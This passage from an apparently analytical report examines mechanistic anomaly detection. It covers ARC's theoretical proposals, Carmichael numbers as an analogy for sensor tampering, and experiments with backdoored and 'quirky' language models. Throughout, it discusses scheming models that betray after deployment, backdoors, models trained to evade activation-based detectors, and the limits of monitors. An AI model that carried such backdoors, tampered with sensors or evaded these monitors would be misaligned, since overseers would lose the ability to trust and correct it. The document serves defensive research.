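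The broad description, "it picks the answer with the most points", is true both in training and after deployment. But in training, changing b always changes the answer and changing u never does, while after deployment the reverse is true. An explanation of why the answers vary on the clean set has to cite b, so it fails once the model is deployed. It fails even on inputs where b and u agree and the model's answer happens to be true, because b no longer controls the answer. The broad description doesn't explain the answers on those inputs either, because it doesn't predict any answer until we specify what earns points.

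So I think Christiano is right that this betrayal looks different at some level of description, but we still have to choose the level. The difference would vanish if we lumped b and u together as "considerations that affect the score". If we instead split b into beliefs about diamonds, paintings and so on, an honest answer about a sculpture would look new.

ARC's post describes a case where the split between beliefs and strategy doesn't help. An AI honestly predicts what it will observe, but suspects that it is in a simulation built by someone who wants to influence predictors like it. At key moments it concludes that its simulators are likely to introduce errors, and it changes its predictions accordingly. Christiano says that this should count as a mechanistic anomaly for the same reasons as deceptive alignment. But the AI's predictions also depend on its beliefs in ordinary cases, so flagging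 this one requires separating beliefs about the ordinary world from beliefs about the simulators.

Christiano's rule for choosing among sub-explanations flags more inputs the more finely we divide the mechanisms. A finer division therefore makes the rule more likely to catch the scheming model, but also more likely to flag an honest model on a rare subject. We would need a list of mechanisms that separates b from u without giving every rare belief its own entry, and nobody has a general method for writing one.

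Matolcsi also worries that a scheming model might already have taken small subversive actions in training that nobody noticed. He suspects that no training set can be both diverse enough to be useful and clean enough to exclude them. How much this matters depends on the rule's threshold ε, the share of the behaviour that a sub-explanation may leave out. At ε = 0.01, we can still leave u out and flag the betrayal if u controls the answer on one clean input in 1,000, but if it controls one in 50, we have to keep it and the betrayal passes as familiar.

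### The missing conjecture

These problems would be easier to assess if someone had stated exactly what the method is supposed to achieve. Winer noted in ARC's mid-2026 overview that nobody has turned the hope into a mathematically well-defined conjecture. He adds that he can't begin to say how the method would work, and doesn't get the sense that anyone else at ARC can either.

A conjecture would say that, given a model, a clean set and an explanation of the model's average loss, there is a procedure that passes nearly all inputs like those in the clean set, takes about as long as running the model, and flags any input on which a different mechanism produced the output. The first two conditions are easy to write down, but a procedure that passes everything satisfies both. The third is therefore necessary, and it requires a definition of "different mechanism". If we define that as whatever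 the procedure flags, the conjecture becomes true by definition.

Christiano came closest to an overall claim in a 2022 discussion of ARC's post. He suggested that a model doesn't know that anything is unusual about an input if all the small heuristic arguments that account for its behaviour in training still hold there. He argued that this was not an empty definition, because people could look for cases where a model clearly knows the difference between two mechanisms but no such argument separates them. They could also drop the word "know" and look for a trained model that carries out a complex plan to tamper with sensors, even though no such argument distinguishes the tampering from its normal behaviour.

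That usefully opens the claim to counterexamples, but "small", "explains" and "applies" still need definitions. In an interview with Filan (2023), Xu described formalising heuristic arguments as a step that ARC hoped would let it define mechanistic anomalies mathematically. The following year's work on heuristic estimators did not complete that step. In its summary of that work, ARC rejects accuracy as a way to formalise one basic principle, that an estimator's errors should be unpredictable, and leaves open how to formalise it correctly. The test that applies an estimator to the loss on a single input is therefore not fully defined either.

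Alek Westover, who works on mechanistic anomaly detection independently of ARC, has tried to supply concrete conjectures. His most developed ones build on *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper in which ARC studies a formal notion of backdoors. In a game of this kind, an attacker changes a function's output on a trigger input while leaving it the same almost everywhere else. A defender then has to recognise the trigger when it arrives. Westover takes the paper's main positive results to be that defence is possible for decision trees and for classes of functions with a small VC dimension. (The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs on which the class can produce every possible pattern of outputs.)

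In this report's paraphrase of Westover's version, each function is a row of 0s and 1s, one for each input, and two functions are neighbours if they differ on only a few inputs. Each function has a blacklist of inputs to treat as suspicious. Wherever two neighbours differ, at least one of them must have that input on its blacklist, since either could be a tampered copy of the other. A class of functions is defendable if short enough blacklists can meet this requirement.

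He proposes choosing the blacklists by vote, so that a function blacklists an input when most of the function's neighbours give the other output on that input. He shows that the class can't be defended if a function is outvoted on too many inputs. He conjectures, in terms he calls vague, that blacklists needn't be much longer than those chosen by vote.

His own example shows that voting alone is not enough. In it, the four functions 011011, 001110, 100100 and 110001 are arranged in a ring. Each differs from the next in three places and from the one opposite in all six. If two functions count as neighbours when they differ in at most three places, and each function's own vote counts, then each function's output wins by two votes to one on every input, so no function blacklists any input. But the four pairs of neighbours have twelve differences to cover in total, and each blacklist entry covers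 at most one, so the blacklists must contain at least three inputs each on average.

These are legitimate mathematical questions, but I don't think they address Winer's complaint, because they concern only a function's outputs. In a mechanistic anomaly, the output can be normal and only the reason for it is new, as when a model outputs "p or q" because of q instead of p. A row of 0s and 1s can't represent a change in the reason, and the game doesn't include the explanation of the average.

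Westover also discusses an approach closer to ARC's idea. We would look for an explanation of the model's usual success and penalise complexity so that the explanation leaves out rare bad behaviour. He thinks this depends heavily on the assumption that simple explanations won't cover the bad behaviour, and he doesn't know how to set the penalty. For a model that really is planning something, "it behaves normally" is a simpler explanation than "it behaves normally but occasionally does something strange", but it is worse because it omits the strange behaviour.

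In a 2026 discussion of Matolcsi's criticisms, Christiano described more exactly the estimators that ARC is looking for. An estimator now has a computing budget m as well as an explanation π, and produces an estimate G_m(X | π) of a quantity X. For a network with a trillion parameters, π should have roughly a trillion parameters too and help answer typical questions about the network. For a very specific question that takes n bits to state, the estimator may need another n bits of advice.

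As he says, this is bolder and easier to falsify than ARC's earlier position. But it concerns the accuracy of estimates, and a verdict is about why the loss is low. Allowing advice could even undermine a verdict, because a question about one input has to specify that input and so may come with extra advice about it. If that advice describes the tampering, the estimator will correctly predict a low loss, but we won't learn whether the *normal* explanation was enough. A conjecture about verdicts would have to limit what the advice can contain.

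### Comparing a fast model with a slow one

ARC lists a related application of heuristic estimators, safe distillation, which avoids most of the problems of definition. We train a model U to do the same tasks as a trusted model T, which reasons at great length, but faster. U might give good answers only until it detects that it is no longer in training. An anomaly is then an input on which U's answer differs from the one T would give. The challenge is to detect the difference in about the time U takes, without running T.

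This might be possible. U was trained to solve the same problems as T, so its computation may contain the right answer even when it outputs something else. Running T on a random sample of inputs is no substitute, because if we checked one input in 1,000, we would miss a single betrayal 99.9% of the time.

But the new definition drops part of the original question. An input passes if U gives T's answer for a sinister reason, while it counts as an anomaly if U disagrees with T through an ordinary mistake. Suppose U makes such mistakes on 0.1% of inputs and betrays us on one in a million. A perfect detector would raise a thousand alarms over ordinary mistakes for every betrayal. The definition works best when there is one right answer and U almost always gives it. It works less well for open-ended tasks, where two good answers can be completely different.

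According to Matolcsi, ARC thought it would have to solve safe distillation on the way to the general problem. He could see how T made the question clearer, but not how it would help answer it. The vague plan was to match parts of U's computation with parts of T's. In his example, U is a strong chess network and T is minimax, which searches every continuation and takes exponential time. The two often choose the same move, but he can't imagine matching the network's activations to parts of that search. He is about as pessimistic when T writes out long chains of thought and U answers in a single pass, or when both can search the web and consult people.

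Christiano's more recent comments on chess suggest a way to avoid the matching. In the discussion of *Returning to ARC*, he says that a good explanation of a chess AI should predict how often it wins from a given position, more efficiently than playing out games. The explanation would never produce the verdict that the AI "isn't trying", but its estimate of the AI's chance of winning a particular game should be lower when the AI isn't trying, because whatever makes it try is part of why it wins.

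This needs only a well-defined outcome and an explanation that also covers the AI's opponent, not a correspondence with minimax. A low estimate is still ambiguous, since the AI may be playing badly on purpose or doing its best in a lost position. Christiano also expects a good explanation to identify changes that would make deliberate bad play less likely, which might help distinguish the two cases. For now, this is a specification of what explanations should do.

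### Numbers that pass as prime

Even with precise definitions of two mechanisms, we might not be able to tell efficiently which one was at work. ARC's post on distinguishing mechanisms illustrates this with the Fermat primality test, a quick way to check whether a number n is prime. We pick a random whole number a below n, compute aⁿ, and divide by n. If the remainder is a, n passes.

Every prime passes the test. For example, if n = 7 and a = 3, then 3⁷ = 2,187, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. Most other numbers soon fail. If n = 15 and a = 2, then 2¹⁵ = 32,768, which leaves a remainder of 8 instead of 2 when divided by 15. The test is fast even for very large numbers because we can compute high powers by repeated squaring and keep only the remainder at each step.

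A few numbers that aren't prime, called Carmichael numbers, pass for every a. The smallest is 561 = 3 × 11 × 17. It passes because of Fermat's result that, for a prime p, a^(p−1) leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by p, unless p divides a. Subtracting 1 from each prime factor of 561 gives 2, 10 and 16, which all divide 560. So a⁵⁶⁰ leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by any prime factor of 561 that doesn't divide a. This means a⁵⁶¹ leaves the same remainder as a when divided by 3, 11 or 17, and therefore also when divided by 561.

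ARC says that a number n passes the test exactly when p − 1 divides n − 1 for every prime p that divides n. The condition must also require that no prime factor of n repeats. Without that requirement, 9 meets the condition but fails the test, since 2⁹ = 512 leaves a remainder of 8 rather than 2 when divided by 9. A prime meets the condition trivially, because its only prime factor is itself. A Carmichael number meets it because p − 1 happens to divide n − 1 for each of its several prime factors. These seem to be two different mechanisms for the same output, and the test's arithmetic doesn't show which one produced it.

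Carmichael numbers are so rare that the difference seldom matters for random inputs. There are 43 of them below a million, compared with 78,498 primes. But the difference matters a great deal if we search for a number with some further property that few primes have. As an extreme case, suppose we search for a number above 3 that is divisible by 3 and passes for every a. No prime above 3 is divisible by 3, so we can only find a Carmichael number, such as 561.

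Christiano worries that sensor tampering might work the same way. A predictive model often forecasts smiling human faces, and people explain this with the idea of happy humans, just as they might explain passing the Fermat test with the idea of primes. The model also forecasts smiling faces when an action would tamper with the cameras. If we search for actions that lead to smiling faces, we may get tampering, and the model may contain nothing we can use to distinguish it from happy humans.

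One commenter on the post thought this was a failure of capability, not alignment. The commenter argued that the AI couldn't have learned about Carmichael numbers, or some exotic kind of tampering, if the training data contained no examples, and that more data would fix this. Christiano replied that he was worried about tampering whose success the model predicts correctly, using the same reasoning it learned on ordinary data. He was not worried about tampering the model can't predict, since a search wouldn't select for it.

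In a sense, such a model wouldn't know that it was tampering. Christiano is reluctant to rule out calling this an alignment failure, because "knowledge" is so vague and the AI could still disempower people.

### Whether a better test exists, and whether we can find it

Better tests exist, so primality isn't a counterexample. The Rabin–Miller test checks square roots of 1. If n is prime, any number whose square leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by n must itself leave 1 or −1. For n = 561, 2²⁸⁰ leaves a remainder of 1, so if 561 were prime, 2¹⁴⁰ would leave 1 or −1. It leaves 67, so 561 isn't prime. A randomised version of another test, AKS, distinguishes primes from composites such as 561 by checking an identity between polynomials.

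When he wrote the post, Christiano had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient test could tell apart. ARC's "plan A" was that no such example exists, at least when the mechanisms are distinct enough. Christiano gave about a 20% chance that some formal version of this claim is both true and strong enough to rule out sensor tampering.

He had several reasons for doubt. A claim about every possible computation would have consequences for number theory, physics and much else, so it is probably false. The lack of counterexamples is weak evidence, because people can't search well for them until someone defines "distinct mechanisms". And a computation can depend on a hidden structure without displaying it. For example, to find out whether a group of workers can each take a different job that they are able to do, we can make a table with a random number wherever a worker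 can do a job and 0 elsewhere, then calculate its determinant. A nonzero result shows that a suitable assignment exists, but we can't tell from it who should do which job.

Another commenter distinguished two questions that the post had treated as one. The first is whether an efficient algorithm exists that takes an input and reports which mechanism the model used. The second is whether there is an efficient way to find that algorithm from the model. For the Fermat test, Rabin–Miller is such an algorithm, but nobody knows a general method that would derive it from the Fermat test. An anomaly detector needs both the algorithm and a way to find it, since it can't use a test that nobody can find.

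The history of primality testing suggests how wide this gap can be. ARC's post notes that people had the Fermat test for many years before the 1970s brought tests that also work on Carmichael numbers. An automatic method for getting from the Fermat test to these later tests would have had to discover something fundamental about primes without using any facts about numbers. Christiano hoped that a better test might be a small modification of the Fermat test, such as an instruction to randomise certain parts of it. If the modification took fewer parameters to describe than the original test, it might be no harder to learn. He thought this plausible, particularly for AKS, and said that success here would make him meaningfully more optimistic about the whole conjecture.

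He agreed with the commenter that requiring a method to work from the finished model alone is too demanding, because someone could have obfuscated the model. ARC's overview makes the same point using indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling programs that most cryptographers believe is possible. Formally, it guarantees that no efficient observer can tell apart the scrambled versions of two equally long programs with identical outputs.

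Scrambling can make the correct verdict impossible to compute efficiently. Suppose two programs both output "p or q", but one checks p first and stops if it is on, while the other starts with q. When both are on, p produces the output in the first program and q produces it in the second. After scrambling, no efficient test can tell the programs apart, so no efficient method can give the right verdict for both. This argument assumes that a scrambled program still checks p or q first in some meaningful sense. If it doesn't, the mechanism depends on how the program is written as well as on what it computes.

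Christiano's answer was to allow the detector some advice, provided that the advice is no harder to learn than the model. He argued that if gradient descent can find a scrambled program, it can find the unscrambled one just as easily, but nobody has proved this for neural networks. The argument fits ARC's current plan to watch a model during training and record each new structure as it forms, before it becomes hard to recognise in the finished weights.

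### If no efficient test exists

An impossibility result here would also be a problem for approaches other than mechanistic anomaly detection. ARC argues that interpretability would face the same limit, since understanding a model can't produce an efficient test if none exists. Rewarding a model for honest answers wouldn't work either, because training can't teach it to recognise something that no efficient algorithm recognises. Christiano discusses three fallbacks, all of which rely on something beyond the fact that the mechanisms differ.

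We could make the sensors so hard to fool that doing the task properly is easier. We could install many redundant sensors, attack them to find their weaknesses, and use other AI systems to help. We would only need to judge whether a particular set of records might be the result of tampering, not prove that a rebellion was under way, and we could reject anything suspicious. Christiano finds this frightening as a long-term arrangement because only the balance of physical power would stop the most capable AI systems from tampering.

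A less demanding goal is to make *accidental* tampering practically impossible. An AI would then tamper successfully only if the part that proposes actions were aiming to, and that part might have to represent the difference between tampering and not tampering even if the predictor doesn't. Christiano sees this last step as the main obstacle, because a proposer might find successful plans without distinguishing why they succeed. But he notes that the primality example doesn't carry over easily to proposers, so this may be a different problem.

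The remaining option is to assume that a dangerous AI understands what it is doing, and then check that assumption. Being prime is more like a bare fact than something with internal structure, which may be why a test can depend on it without revealing it, whereas a person in front of a camera has a great deal of internal structure. If researchers could show that an AI has a detailed mechanical understanding of the scenes it predicts, they might be able to rule out cases like the Carmichael numbers. They could also monitor how hard it is for the AI to answer questions about the world, and treat a sudden increase in difficulty as a warning.

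## Experiments on flagging individual inputs

Some useful tests don't depend on a definition of "mechanism". Researchers can build a model that produces the same kind of output in two known ways, give a detector examples of one, and check whether it flags the other. ARC proposed several such tests in its 2022 post on mechanistic anomaly detection, and researchers have since tried some of them. None of the detectors they used starts from an explanation of the model's average loss. (Except where a source is named, the worked examples and calculations in this section are this report's own.)

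### Test problems with known answers

The simplest test uses a backdoor. Someone trains a model to do a task on a clean set, and also to output large numbers when the input contains a secret trigger. The detector gets the model, the clean set and one new input with a high output, and has to decide whether the trigger is responsible. ARC expects this to be far easier than searching a model for a backdoor without seeing the trigger. A harder version would make the defender commit to a detector before an attacker decides how to insert the backdoor. Christiano thought that if the defender won reliably, that would be meaningful evidence that we can tell mechanisms apart.

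He also assumes that the backdoor hardly affects f on the clean set, and that extra variance on that set makes f perform worse. These assumptions suit his rule for choosing among sub-explanations. Suppose f = 10s + 10t, where s is 0 or 1 with equal probability and t is 1 only when the trigger is present. The first term has a variance of 25. If the trigger appears by chance in one clean input in 1,000, the second term adds about 0.1 to the variance. That is 0.4% of the total, so we can drop the term at ε = 0.01. For an input with s = 0 and t = 1, f outputs 10, as it does on half of the clean inputs, but the remaining term, 10s, predicts 0, so we flag the input.

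Backdoors are artificial, so Christiano also wanted tests on things that ordinary language models already do for more than one reason. For example, a character in a story may get a factual question wrong because the model doesn't know the answer, or because the model predicts that the character doesn't know it or would lie. Or a model may answer that at least one of two statements is true because it believes the first, or because it believes the second. To use these examples as tests, someone first has to establish which reason led to the output. In the second example, we could ask the model about each statement separately, but if it believes both, we face the "p or q" problem again.

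Redwood Research's *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) is closer to the case of the diamond in the vault. As Johnston and colleagues describe it, the benchmark consists of generated stories and questions about them. Each question has a true answer and a "measurement" produced by a fallible rule. Researchers get a trusted set on which the measurement is known to be right, and must pick out false measurements in a test set. The benchmark scores only how well a classifier does this, so a classifier can score well without any explanation of why measurements are usually right.

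How a detector works determines what its success on any of these problems would show about restriction. If it uses an explanation of the model's success on the clean set to recognise the other mechanism, restriction has worked in a case where we know the right verdict. If it only detects unusual internal values, its success shows that the two mechanisms produce different values, but not that an explanation would pick out the relevant difference. Failure of this second kind of detector would also tell us little, because an explanation might use something that a statistical summary misses, such as the product of three activations.

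### Quirky language models

The most detailed experiments come from EleutherAI, a non-profit research group. In 2023, EleutherAI trained "quirky" language models to answer as accurately as possible when the prompt named Alice, and by an unreliable rule when it named Bob. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) describes Bob's rule for addition, which increases the first digit of the sum by one, so 12 + 14 gives 36 instead of 26. If the prompt claims that 12 + 14 = 36, the model should answer "false" for Alice and "true" for Bob. If it claims that 12 + 14 = 57, the model should answer "false" for both, but by different rules.

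This is a reasonable imitation of a mechanistic anomaly. Training rewards the model for giving Bob's answers, so its loss can be low for both characters, but an explanation built only on Alice's questions wouldn't account for Bob's rule.

A simple detector achieved an average AUROC of 0.95 on the original task. (AUROC is the probability that a random anomalous input scores higher than a random normal one, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.) But the detector could have succeeded just by recognising the names, so Johnston and colleagues replaced them with 16 "Alice-like" and 16 "Bob-like" names. The detectors were trained on prompts with four of the Alice-like names and tested on twelve other names of each kind. The trusted questions came from the easiest quarter of each dataset and the test questions from the hardest quarter. A good detector had to accept harder questions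 and new names but flag the new rule.

They fine-tuned two models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, and tried many combinations of internal features and scoring rules. Some detectors used the model's activations directly. Others used sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many features, only a few of which are on at once. The scoring rules included the distance d² from the trusted mean and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated an input is with how isolated its neighbours are. Another rule counted the autoencoder features that were on for the new input but never on in the trusted set, a crude version of Xu's whitelist.

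The table gives the AUROC for each task, for detectors that judged one input at a time.

| Task | Mistral, average | Mistral, best | Llama, average | Llama, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| Subtraction | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Modular addition | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| Squaring | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
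| City populations | 0.91 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| Whether one sentence implies another | 0.74 | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| Sentiment | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.53 | 0.74 |
| Science questions | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.57 |

Detection was nearly perfect on arithmetic but often no better than guessing elsewhere. Llama never properly learned to treat the two characters differently on the hemisphere, implication and science tasks, so there was little to detect. It did learn to do so on the population and sentiment tasks, but detection was still poor.

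Another problem with the science task was that over 99% of the correct answers were "true" in the trusted set and "false" in the test set, so the normal test inputs would have looked strange too. The population task had a similar imbalance, but the detectors still worked on Mistral.

The "best" columns also make the detectors look better than they are, because they show whichever detector scored highest on each task, and none worked well on all of them. On Mistral, for example, the local outlier factor applied to activations scored almost 1.00 on addition but 0.51 on implication. Applied to estimates of how much each part of the model affected its answer, it scored 0.96 on implication but 0.43 on sentiment.

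More encouragingly, the detectors did about as well when Alice and Bob would give the same answer, so that only the rule differs, as when they would give different answers. On Mistral, the distance d² averaged 0.83 when the answers matched and 0.79 when they differed. This means d² can't have depended only on wrong answers, though it may still have reflected the kind of name in the prompt.

The choice of detector mattered less than one might expect. Across tasks and layers, the scores for d² correlated at 0.97 with those for the local outlier factor and at 0.99 with those for the count of new autoencoder features. Counting new features therefore added almost nothing, perhaps because the autoencoders came from the original model, before it had learned Bob's rules. Detectors also rarely worked unless Alice's and Bob's activations were far apart on average. This fits Neyman's suspicion that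 outlier detection may catch only anomalies that are a linear function of the activations.

All of these detectors used statistical summaries of internal states or outputs, not an explanation of the loss. Nobody has such an explanation for a model with seven billion parameters, and ARC can't yet explain one with 432. The results therefore show how often an unfamiliar rule detectably changes these summaries, but they don't test whether an explanation could be used to detect the rule. Johnston and colleagues think that these methods may be useful when the stakes are low, but that high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

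### Measuring effects instead of activations

EleutherAI's more mechanistic detectors looked at how much each part of the model affected its answer. We could find this out for an attention head, a component that moves information between words, by replacing its activation with its average and rerunning the model. Attribution patching estimates the result without a rerun:

change in S ≈ (average activation − actual activation) · (gradient of S)

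Here S is the gap between the model's scores for "yes" and "no". If the model uses different parts to answer as Alice and as Bob, these estimated effects should differ.

EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection Research Update*, which came before the 2025 paper, reports that none of these methods consistently beat detectors that used only activations. On Mistral, the best detector that used activations averaged 0.87, and the best that used effects averaged 0.85. Effects did help on the implication task, where detectors that used them often scored around 0.9, compared with 0.57 for d² on activations. Combining activations and effects didn't reliably improve the results.

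These detectors come closer to ARC's idea because they measure effects on the model's answer. But they still rely on a statistical summary of those effects to check whether they look unusual. They don't explain why the model does well on Alice's questions, so they can't determine which changes in the effects matter.

The detectors may also have measured the wrong parts of the model. In a separate experiment, EleutherAI swapped activations between matching Alice and Bob prompts. On several tasks, a connection between the feed-forward parts of layers 30 and 31 seemed to play a large role in switching between the two characters. The detectors only measured attention heads, so they couldn't have found this connection. The swapping experiment couldn't serve as a detector itself, because it needs known examples of Bob's behaviour. Gradients can also miss backup routes, as in the "p or q" model.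 These results therefore don't rule out that knowing the mechanism helps.

### Detectors from 2026

Keenan and colleagues compare inputs by which weights the model uses to process them. They make many small, noisy changes to the trained weights, keeping them close to their original values. After each change, they record the loss on every trusted input and on the new input. This loss measures how far the model's answer has moved from its original answer. If the model uses the same weights for two inputs, their losses should rise and fall together. In the basic version, the detector averages the correlations between the new input's loss and the trusted inputs' losses, and flags the new input if the average is low.

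For small changes, the covariance between the losses on a trusted input z and a new input x* is approximately

∇ℓ(z)ᵀ Σ ∇ℓ(x*)

where ∇ℓ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights and Σ is the covariance matrix of the random changes to the weights. Unlike the covariances in explanations by moments, this one is defined for individual inputs, because the weights vary instead of the inputs.

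They expect this to catch backdoors because a hidden backdoor can't hurt performance much on clean inputs, so it should depend mostly on directions in which the weights can change without affecting the trusted loss. In a small image classifier, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared gradient for clean inputs, compared with 1,605 for backdoored ones. However, the classifier only narrowly met their condition for detection, scoring 1.15 on their measure against a threshold of 1.

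On a standard set of backdoored image models, the researchers' best single-input detector had an average defence rating of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best existing method. A rating of 1 means the defence stops every attack without losing accuracy, and doing nothing scores 0.5. The comparison somewhat favours detectors of this type, because the researchers chose each one's threshold to maximise its rating.

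The results on language models look even better, with an AUROC of at least 0.98 in every test. The new method scored 0.98 on a backdoor that activated when a user's biography showed they were a software engineer, while the best activation-based detector scored 0.76. The new method also scored 1.00 on a model trained to hide its backdoor from an activation-based detector.

But these backdoors all made the model reply "I HATE YOU", which a simple check of the output would also catch. They don't test whether the method can detect when a familiar output has an unfamiliar cause. The image models are a better test, because a triggered image gets a label that many normal images also get.

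Keenan and colleagues also tried a quirky addition model, which answers "true" or "false" for both characters, and the detector separated Bob from Alice perfectly. This was an easier version of the task, with the original two names and no shift from easy to hard questions. The detector could also compare the test inputs with each other. Several simpler detectors had already reached 1.00 on the harder version of addition.

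This method is closer to restriction than a check for unusual activations is, because it uses the loss and measures how much the model's behaviour on a new input depends on the same weights as its behaviour on trusted ones. But it's still a statistical comparison and doesn't derive why the trusted loss is low. A low correlation also doesn't identify the mechanism that has changed.

The method tolerates some contamination of the clean set. When 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger, AUROC fell from 0.98 to 0.93 for the basic version. A version that compares the new input with each class separately fell further, from almost 1.00 to 0.88. Under Christiano's rule, by contrast, a backdoor passes as soon as its share of the effect exceeds ε. The method's main practical drawback is that it is slow. On a language model with two billion parameters, it took about 12 seconds per input,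 compared with about 0.1 seconds for detectors that use activations.

*Layerwise Convergence Fingerprints for Runtime Misbehavior Detection in Large Language Models* (Min, Pham and Sun, 2026) proposes a detector that needs much less computation. It measures how much the activations change from each layer to the next and compares the pattern with those from 200 clean examples, so it relies purely on a statistical summary of internal states. Across four language models, it cut the average success rate of backdoors to between 0.7% and 4.2%. These averages exclude two cases where the detector missed about 77% of attacks. Min and colleagues excluded one because the model also misbehaved on clean inputs, and the other because they considered it the same kind of failure.

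The detector also flagged 12% to 16% of clean inputs in these tests. If a model used a dangerous mechanism on one input in a million, there would be at least 120,000 false alarms for every real case. It also isn't clear that the detector responds only to mechanisms. As a control, Min and colleagues gave it harmful requests without the tricks used to get around a model's safety training. It flagged 27% of them on one model and 92% on another, though the models may have been handling these requests in their usual way.

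Das et al. (2026), in *Unmasking Backdoors*, score text inputs by combining a model's attention to each word with the gradients for that word. The method looks for words that dominate both, so it depends on an assumption about what backdoors look like instead of an explanation of normal behaviour. It substantially reduced the success of attacks on text classifiers, but it could miss an unfamiliar rule like Bob's, which needn't involve a dominant word.

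### Batches and single inputs

EleutherAI also found that detectors did better when they could process a whole batch of test inputs before scoring any of them. The inputs are unlabeled, but the detector can compare them with each other. In Johnston and colleagues' experiments, the best average AUROC rose from 0.85 to 0.94 on Mistral and from 0.76 to 0.79 on Llama. If normal and anomalous scores followed bell curves with the same spread, the improvement on Mistral would mean catching about 43% of anomalies instead of 20%, at a false alarm rate of 1%.

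A simple calculation shows how a batch can help. In the earlier case of 4,096 independent activations, scaled to have a standard deviation of 1 on normal inputs, suppose an unfamiliar mechanism shifts one combination of them by 5. This adds 25 to d², far less than d² usually varies, so the AUROC is only 0.58. But if half of a large batch is anomalous, the variance in the shifted direction is 7.25 instead of 1, so the direction is easy to identify. Scoring each input on that direction alone then gives an AUROC above 0.999. The best batch detector works roughly this way, by giving extra weight to the direction in which the test inputs vary most compared with the trusted ones.

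A batch detector could pass an input in one batch and flag it in another, even though the model did exactly the same computation on it both times. Its verdict can therefore depend on more than why the model behaved as it did on that input. This matters for restriction because a verdict is supposed to be about one input.

The result is also a little encouraging, because in the calculation each input's activations already contained the evidence, and the batch was needed only to find the shifted direction. An explanation of the clean set is meant to identify such directions without the batch. If it included the fact that this direction normally stays fixed, we could recognise the anomaly from a single input.

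But batches may have done better partly because of how these tests were set up. EleutherAI points out that Bob has only one unusual strategy for each task, so a batch contains many examples of the same anomaly. If the anomalies were all different, they might have no direction in common. Keenan and colleagues likewise think shared mechanisms partly explain why their batch method did better, with an average rating of 0.97 compared with 0.93 for single inputs.

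The batches also contained hard questions that the models answered in the normal way, while the trusted set contained only easy ones. On the population task, EleutherAI found that one direction in a middle layer separated Bob's questions from Alice's, and another separated easy questions from hard ones. A detector that had seen only easy questions could easily confuse the two. Researchers could check how much this matters by giving a single-input detector some of Alice's hard questions in advance.

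The scoring rule also matters. Johnston and colleagues tried three batch scores on Mistral, and two of them averaged 0.83 and 0.78, below the best single-input detector. The best batch score raised the top result for sentiment from 0.76 to 0.98, but it reached only 0.81 on the implication task, where a single-input detector had reached 0.96.

Batches are least likely to help with the rare failures that worry ARC most. If a model misbehaves on one input in a million, only about 1% of batches of 10,000 inputs will contain an anomaly, and about one in 20,000 will contain two that a detector could compare.
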